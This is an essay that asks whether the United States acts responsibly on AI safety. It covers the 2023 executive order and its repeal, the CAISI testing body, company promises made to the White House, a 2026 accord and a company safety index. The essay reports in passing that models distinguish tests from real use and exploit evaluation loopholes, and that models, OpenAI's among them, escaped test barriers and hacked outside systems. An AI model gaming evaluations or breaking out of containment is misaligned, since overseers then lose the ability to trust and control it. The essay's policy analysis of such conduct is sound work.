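# Is the United States a Responsible Actor in AI Safety?

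## What it means for a state to act responsibly on AI

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether someone misuses a system or the system itself goes wrong. Companies do most of this work because they build the systems. Governments decide what the companies must do, what they may sell abroad, and how soldiers and officials use the technology. The United States government's choices matter more than any other government's because most of the industry operates under American law.

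Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in its running collection *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Chips designed by Nvidia, a Californian company, supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The same institute counted 50 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. American control has limits. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, and the American lead over China is much smaller in models than in hardware. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the lead in models at 2.7% in March 2026,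 though both countries have released stronger models since.

AI puts people everywhere at risk. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by late 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science whose advisers came from over 30 countries and international organisations. That is about twice the American population, so at least about half of the users live in other countries, whose voters have no say over American policy. AI can also harm people who don't use it. Fewer than one person in ten probably used it across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but a disease engineered with AI's help would reach people there too.

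A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Its model weights are a very large set of numbers that store what it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Developers often keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Because some releases cannot be undone, much of the policy debate concerns pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it.

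Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into three groups. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make such weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities this would require but were improving in them. Models have become far more capable since. Systemic risks are harms to society that wide use of AI can cause without any single failure, such as lost jobs or a decline in people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

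### Two ideas of state responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility", including liability for a harm and the duties that come with a role. International lawyers have mostly developed the idea of states' liability for harm, while scholars of international relations have mostly developed the idea that states have duties because of their role.

Under the international law principle of due diligence, a state must take reasonable care to prevent activity on its territory from seriously harming other states. In the classic case, which the United States won, an arbitral tribunal in 1941 held Canada responsible for fumes from a privately run smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged farmland in Washington State. A state that took reasonable care has met this duty even if harm follows. How much care is reasonable depends on the size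 of the danger, what the state knew and what means it had.

An AI developer in San Francisco is only loosely comparable to the Trail smelter, because the smelter's damage had already happened and experts could trace it to a chimney. The gravest AI risks have not yet come about, and people disagree about how likely they are. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) tries to overcome this problem with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay when the harm could be grave and irreversible. The paper argues that this is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. The argument depends heavily on the first claim, and the paper acknowledges that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact contours.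 It makes a reasonable case that states have a duty to do something, but gives little guidance on which rules would fulfil that duty.

The law is weaker still once harm has occurred. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) finds that basic questions of compensation and liability for cross-border AI harm are underdeveloped, and looks for models in nuclear accident liability and vaccine injury funds. People abroad who were harmed by an American AI system could not count on redress, so it matters more that the US government takes care beforehand.

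The second idea ties responsibility to power. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull argued that states keep a degree of order among themselves without a government above them, and that great powers have a special part in it. He held that they are great powers partly "by right" (quoted in E-International Relations) and not only through strength, since they hold a recognised rank and manage their relations with one another for the sake of general order. In LSE's *What is the role of great powers in the international politics of climate change*, Robert Falkner describes an exchange in which great powers look beyond their national interest and receive special rights in return. The usual example of such rights is a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council.

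Bukovansky, Clark and colleagues (2012), in *Special Responsibilities*, begin from Barack Obama's remark in Beijing in 2009 that China's growing economy brought growing responsibilities. They argue that responsibility for a global risk should fall on whoever can do most for the people most vulnerable to it, since those people depend on what the capable do or fail to do. They hold that the United States has a duty to act on climate change because its emissions helped cause the problem, it has the means, and acting would not impoverish Americans. The first two reasons apply fairly easily to AI. Opponents of regulation would contest the third, and some of them argue that winning the AI race is itself the responsible course.

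The best-known diplomatic statement of the idea comes from *Whither China* (Zoellick, 2005), a speech in which the US deputy secretary of state urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder". He said that all states pursue their interests, but a responsible one also works to sustain the international system that benefits it. He called on China to explain its military spending and doctrine openly. He also said that the results of China's promise to act against intellectual property theft were not yet evident, and that Washington still wanted to see tough punishment for violators of China's new export controls.

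Fourteen years later, Zoellick (2019), in *Can America and China Be Stakeholders?*, conceded that the speech had implied the United States would be "the umpire of China's choices". He also accused his own country of subverting the system it had built, citing its refusal to allow new judges onto the World Trade Organization's appeals body. Because the standard is American, it is fair to apply it to the United States.

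Realists, who explain world politics by power and interest, doubt that great powers behave this way. Walt (2013), reviewing *Special Responsibilities*, observed that few great powers act on such duties and that governments sometimes invoke special responsibilities to exempt themselves from rules that bind weaker states. The climate record supports him. According to *Great powers, climate change and global responsibilities*, the great powers played a prominent part in making environmental rules, but they often failed to lead and disagreed deeply about who owed what. Bull himself, late in life, called the United States and the Soviet Union "the great irresponsibles". This is good evidence of how states are likely to act, but it doesn't settle what can be asked of them. Walt's more useful point is that cooperation is most likely when the strongest states see their own interest in it. A government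 that restrains its AI companies for selfish reasons protects foreigners just as much as one that does so from duty, so it makes sense to judge states by their conduct rather than their motives.

### Five tests

Together, the two ideas lead to five questions to ask about any policy. Is there a binding rule? Is it public, and do officials apply it evenly? Does it outlast a change of government? Does anyone enforce it? Does the state accept the limits it asks of others?

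The question about binding rules comes from due diligence, because a state that relies on the goodwill of companies has taken little care itself. Company pledges and summit declarations leave everyone free to change their minds. But a binding rule can miss the main danger. Druzin and colleagues criticize the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, for not directly addressing the risk of extinction. Voluntary action also sometimes works. American companies added the safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 even though no general federal law required them to.

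Public rules matter because other governments cannot otherwise judge how careful a state is, which was Zoellick's complaint about Chinese military policy. States should also apply their rules evenly. Officials who can waive a rule for one company and invoke it against another gain power over the industry without necessarily making the public safer. Some secrecy is still justified. A government that published exactly how it tests whether models can help make biological weapons would aid people trying to make them.

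Due diligence is a duty of the state, whoever governs it, and other countries can't rely much on a protection that lapses with an election. But AI changes quickly, and a lasting statute can keep a mistake in force. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, advised Congress that rules for AI may need frequent revision.

Enforcement is the hardest of the five to judge from outside, because an absence of fines may mean that companies obey or that nobody is checking. Even an inspector who fully enforced a testing rule could pass a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations.

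Great-power responsibility adds the test of whether a state accepts the limits it asks of others. This guards against the self-exemption that Walt describes, but a government that asks nothing of others passes automatically, and two rivals can pass by holding each other to the same low standard. Unequal limits are also sometimes legitimate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, set different obligations for states with and without nuclear weapons.

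### Better than others, or good enough

A state could pass all five tests with a trivial rule. How much the rule must achieve depends on whether "responsible" means doing better than other states or doing enough given the risk.

The relative standard is easier to apply. The Congressional Research Service reports that an EU law sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for each class, while China writes narrower laws for particular technologies, with heavy state involvement. It also reports that Britain has so far held back from general regulation, much as the United States has, so the United States is not alone by this standard.

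But comparison with other states is an unreliable test, because a country that changes nothing looks better when the others do less. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, noted that the word "safety" did not appear in the 2025 statement on AI from the G7, a group of seven large democracies. The European Commission had withdrawn a proposed law on AI liability, and Britain kept delaying its own AI bill. Kraus ranks the Trump administration's influence first among the causes of this retreat, ahead of geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's commercial success. However, France, Germany and Italy were already arguing for voluntary self-regulation of general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Donald Trump's re-election.

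States also differ in how much danger they can create. A country with no frontier AI developer can neglect AI safety and endanger few people beyond its borders, but if the United States did the same, most frontier AI development would go unsupervised. The United States should therefore do more than countries that can create less danger.

The absolute standard avoids these problems but requires a measure of the danger that nobody has. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought the technology could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The Congressional Research Service reports that opponents of new regulation think existing law and the industry's own measures can handle the risks. This uncertainty creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench rules that do not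 work, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. Much of the dispute over American conduct comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Part of that dispute can be avoided with a more modest form of the standard, under which a government's rules are judged by whether they address the dangers it has itself acknowledged.

### Who makes American AI policy

Several bodies share power over AI in the United States, and they can act against one another. Only Congress can write general and lasting national rules for private companies, and it has written few. The Congressional Research Service found that members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, nearly half of them as provisions of spending or defence legislation. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Treaties need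 the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

The fifty states can legislate where Congress has not. According to Stanford HAI, state legislatures have passed a record number of AI bills while federal policy moved toward deregulation. Congress can override state laws (preemption), and companies that dislike facing different rules in each state have reason to want it to. Courts decide whether a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution and whether an agency has exceeded its powers. They also hear lawsuits from people who say AI has harmed them. Under international law, a country is responsible for the acts of its regional governments, so a California statute is as much a part of the American record as a federal one.

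Federal agencies mostly rely on powers from older statutes. The two agencies that matter most for AI are both in the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. The Defense Department writes its own rules on weapons and negotiates its own contracts with AI companies.

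The president directs these agencies through executive orders. An order can put an agency to work within days, faster than any statute can, but it cannot give the agency powers that Congress and the Constitution have not granted. A later president can revoke it by signing another order.

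## The 2023 executive order on AI safety and its repeal

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order) on 30 October 2023. It required American companies to tell the government about their most powerful AI models. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

### What developers had to report

Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 also applied to private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a very large model or showed an intent to do so (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights and how they secured those weights. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report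 its location and computing power.

Developers also had to disclose the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and describe what they had done in response. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, to write guidance for these tests. Until that guidance existed, companies had to share the results of any tests they had already run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, be used to influence events, or copy itself. The order did not require anyone to pass a test or get permission to release a model.

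Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

### How the compute threshold worked

The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. These models are usually much smaller than general-purpose ones, but they may be more useful to someone designing a pathogen.

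Engineers can estimate the operations in a training run from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. They measure size in parameters, another word for weights, and text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a typical model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. This gives a simple formula:

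operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures by each other and by six gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

The order required reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do. Such a cluster would take 11.6 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed. Large training runs often achieve only about 40% of full speed, so it would take about a month in practice.

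No general-purpose model released before the repeal is publicly known to have crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, though several developers kept their figures secret. The first to cross it was probably Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released four weeks after the repeal. Outside researchers estimate that training it took several times 10²⁶ operations. Musk had announced in early January 2025 that the main stage of training was complete, so Grok 3 probably crossed the threshold while the order was still in force. At least one American model had already passed the lower biological threshold. EvolutionaryScale reported about 10²⁴ operations for the largest version of ESM3, a protein model it announced in June 2024.

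The reporting duty may have had an effect even though no released model exceeded 10²⁶, because companies also had to report training they were only planning. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. The disadvantage is that compute does not measure danger. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, dangerous abilities appear at lower levels of compute and a fixed threshold misses more of them, so the order told the Commerce Secretary to update the thresholds regularly. The European Union set its own threshold at 10²⁵, which covers many more models.

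### What survived the repeal

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148, whose title describes the measures it cancelled as "harmful". He signed a replacement three days later. The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes the replacement's approach as reducing regulatory burdens and promoting innovation. The replacement directed agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy, and it placed no reporting duty on developers.

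The rules for the government's own use of AI changed less. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to adopt AI faster but also to manage its risks, according to the Congressional Research Service. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them and stop using any that fall short, unless a senior official grants a waiver. These rules protect people who deal with the federal government but do not apply to companies that release models to the public.

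The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan mainly aims for American dominance in AI, but it also treats advanced models as a possible danger to national security and assigns CAISI to study them. The think tank IFP groups CAISI's tasks into hiring frontier AI experts, developing tests and standards, monitoring new models at home and abroad, and sharing the findings. IFP points out that the plan uses "should" rather than "shall", so agencies have no legal duty to carry it out.

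### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit inside NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, and the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Its mandate shifted towards national security and foreign AI. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation still saw a continuation of the institute's core mission. In autumn 2026 the institute became CAISSI. Under the mandate set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and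 looks for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems.

CAISI's mandate requires it to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. But CAISI also tests the products of the companies it defends against foreign regulators. This is a conflict of interest, even if its scientists do their work honestly.

CAISI has very little money for this work. IFP puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 budget year at about $15 million: $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the Action Plan's tasks would cost $26 million a year and the full version $84 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. The administration then asked for $27 million for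 2027, slightly more than IFP's minimum.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. But CAISI has kept some highly regarded scientists, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended.

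No law gives CAISI the right to examine models, so its access depends on agreements with developers. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a web page about its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but that testing continued. The access can be extensive. For a July 2026 report, CAISI tested versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from which the developers had removed some safeguards, so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

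CAISI also develops tests with companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI, which chose the subject. The questions cover knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best was right about 67% of the time. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

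### Published tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published detailed reports on several Chinese models, including reports on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. Its July 2026 report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), shows how such work can check a developer's claims. Z.ai, a Beijing company, had released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June and claimed that its coding ability lay between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private so that no model could have learned the answers in training, GLM-5.2 scored about 42% and Opus 4.8 about 61%. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on this test than the older Opus 4.6.

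GLM-5.2 scored 21% on a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI judged its overall cyber abilities similar to those of a leading American model from four months earlier. It refused most openly malicious requests, but none of the ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating a bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

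CAISI has reported favorable findings about a Chinese model, even though its mandate might suggest a bias against Chinese products. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found it harder to hijack than other Chinese models. Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar result on cyber abilities, placing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models.

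CAISI's freedom to publish is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop releasing its findings on frontier models. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible, because open results help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. NIST (2026) still released the GLM-5.2 report on 17 July. CAISI has also continued to issue general guidance, but the public cannot learn from it how dangerous a particular American model is. NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks.

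### The British comparison

Britain has a much smaller AI industry than the United States but spends much more on testing AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's annual budget at about one-eighth of the British AI Security Institute's. Transformer reports that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. The ratios probably differ because the Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress, while Transformer includes the loan. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

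The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading AI companies, and Transformer puts its total staff at over three times CAISI's. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm they had built for the purpose.

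Neither body can force a company to hand over a model, but publicly available evidence suggests that Britain has made better use of voluntary access. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute discovered and none that CAISI did. CAISI may have reported problems privately, so this does not necessarily reflect a difference in skill.

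The two bodies differ less in formal independence. The British institute is part of a government ministry, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Two former American officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political officials could now soften or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI influence and money. The British case suggests that an institute can do useful work while close to political leaders. But the American case is more concerning because the United States, unlike Britain, has removed a director after four days and restricted its institute's reports on models.

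### The case for and against the repeal

Defenders of the repeal argue that Biden's order was burdensome, had a weak legal basis and was not needed for testing to continue. Their legal argument is the strongest. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, stresses that the reporting duty rested on a Cold War law meant to secure the nation's defence. Congress did not write that law with commercial chatbots in mind, although the law does allow the government to collect information from industry. Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on whether the law authorised the reporting duty.

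The complaint about burdens applies less to section 4.2 than to the rest of the very long order, which also dealt with discrimination and lost jobs. Only a few companies were close to the general threshold. They had to report their training plans, security measures and test results, but at first the order did not require them to run new tests. Trump could have kept this section and dropped the others, or asked Congress to give it a firmer legal basis.

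Testing continued, as CAISI's work on American and Chinese models shows. Critics reply that the government lost its only general power to demand safety information from frontier developers and let its expertise decline just as models became more dangerous. IFP cites spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved markedly better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. The 2023 order had specifically required developers to share test results on finding and exploiting software flaws. Those reports would have gone to the Commerce Department and might not have reached the right people in time, but officials would have had a right to the information.

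The administration's record is also weak by its own standard. Its Action Plan acknowledged that advanced AI could threaten national security and made CAISI responsible for finding out how, but a year later CAISI had little more than half the money that IFP thought necessary for even a minimal version of the job. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 to give CAISI a permanent basis in law. Transformer says the bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, still below IFP's minimum, and would not require developers to submit models. The June 2026 order revived some of the tasks in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it too let developers decide whether to give the government early access.

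## Company promises to the White House, 2023 and 2026

Before Biden signed the 2023 order, his administration obtained a set of voluntary safety promises from leading AI companies. Those promises stayed in place when Trump repealed the order. In September 2026 Trump and six companies signed a new set, and neither set carries penalties.

### The eight commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which called the promises "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

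The companies made eight commitments. They would test their models for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, using both staff and outside testers, and share information about risks with one another and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal employees, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would mark AI-generated sound and images so that people could recognise them, and publish what their models could and could not do. They would also study AI's risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

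The promises were to last until regulations covering the same issues took effect. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then released, so a company slightly behind the leaders could have kept releasing models without the promises ever applying. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

### How well the companies kept their promises

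Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word, and wrote a test for each. To get the point for "empowering" its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

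The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the promises better. If they are right, the high scores are weak evidence that the promises changed what companies did.

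Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. The scores were based on public disclosure, but the companies had promised to protect their weights, not to describe publicly how they did so, and a full description would help attackers. Some low scorers may have had good security that they did not disclose. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without much risk.

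Companies averaged 34% in the second-weakest area, rewards for reporting flaws, and eight scored zero. Secrecy is a poorer excuse here, because a reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with government, because of agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

Some points were easy to get. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, partly because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and so had nothing to mark. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection charities, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. So the average of 53% could be too generous, just as it could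 be too harsh.

Wang and colleagues mainly criticized the design of the promises. The White House did not create a way to monitor whether companies kept them or require companies to report on what they had done. They recommend that future promises be specific and suited to the kind of company making them, and that companies publish evidence of what they have done, for example in a report six months after signing.

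### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI, on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea while talking to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before the signing. Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Zuckerberg, whose company the accord covers, was the main author of the text, though administration officials helped shape it.

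The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed. Both companies had made the 2023 commitments.

The accord fits on one page and sets out four steps, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

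- **Internal controls.** Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** Companies "empower" a team to make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
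- **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties and had no timetable when it was signed. The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to take them, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord's text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

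The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because someone other than the company's managers is supposed to check whether its controls work. It is narrower in other respects. In 2023 the companies promised to publish information about their models and share information about risks with governments, but under the four steps the auditor's findings go to the board. None of the steps mentions protecting model weights, the area where the companies had scored worst.

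The step on internal teams could matter more than it appears to. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI evidently had people who could see the danger but lacked the power to make executives act. The accord does not explain what "empower" means.

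### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. His deputies include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, an under-secretary at the Defense Department. The vice president and the secretaries of defense and the Treasury are also members (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. It adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), so the report is due in mid-February 2027 if the 120 days run from that date.

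*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system through which companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. The leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but no new laws or rules were discussed at the first official meeting.

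The task force includes senior people, but the accord gives it no way to punish a company that breaks its promises. Ferguson's agency, the Federal Trade Commission, can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken public promises about privacy and security as deception. It could try the same with the accord, though it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

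On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed the first dates. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is weaker, as the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

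### What an auditor would check

Under the accord, an auditor examines a company's controls. If a company bars models under test from reaching the internet, for example, an auditor could confirm that a barrier exists, try to get a model past it, check the logs to see whether the alarms went off, and ask whether staff fixed the faults. These checks would be useful. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had bypassed this kind of barrier before breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

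A company could pass such an audit and still release a dangerous model. If it decides to tolerate a high risk and its controls keep the risk at that level, the controls are "operating as intended". The White House statement of 3 December described a broader task for the auditor, to "monitor model safety", which might include judging the model itself. The companies and the government have not explained which task they mean.

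Companies are also to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so at first the auditors may have nothing definite to audit against. The companies set these standards themselves. Deutscher mentions one possible outside standard, a framework for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with advice from several AI companies, but the accord does not require anyone to use it.

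The four steps also leave open who counts as independent when the company chooses and pays the auditor, whether the auditor may examine models that the company uses only internally, and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Financial auditors face similar conflicts of interest, but they work to published accounting standards, and since 2002 an American regulator has inspected the firms that audit listed companies. AI safety auditing has no agreed national standard and no federal inspector. Bills before Congress would create some legal audit duties.

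### American, Chinese and European companies compared

American companies look better when compared with their foreign rivals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July 2026. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the results. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in two of the areas. "Safety frameworks" are companies' published plans for managing severe risks, and "existential safety" is their readiness for future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

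| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
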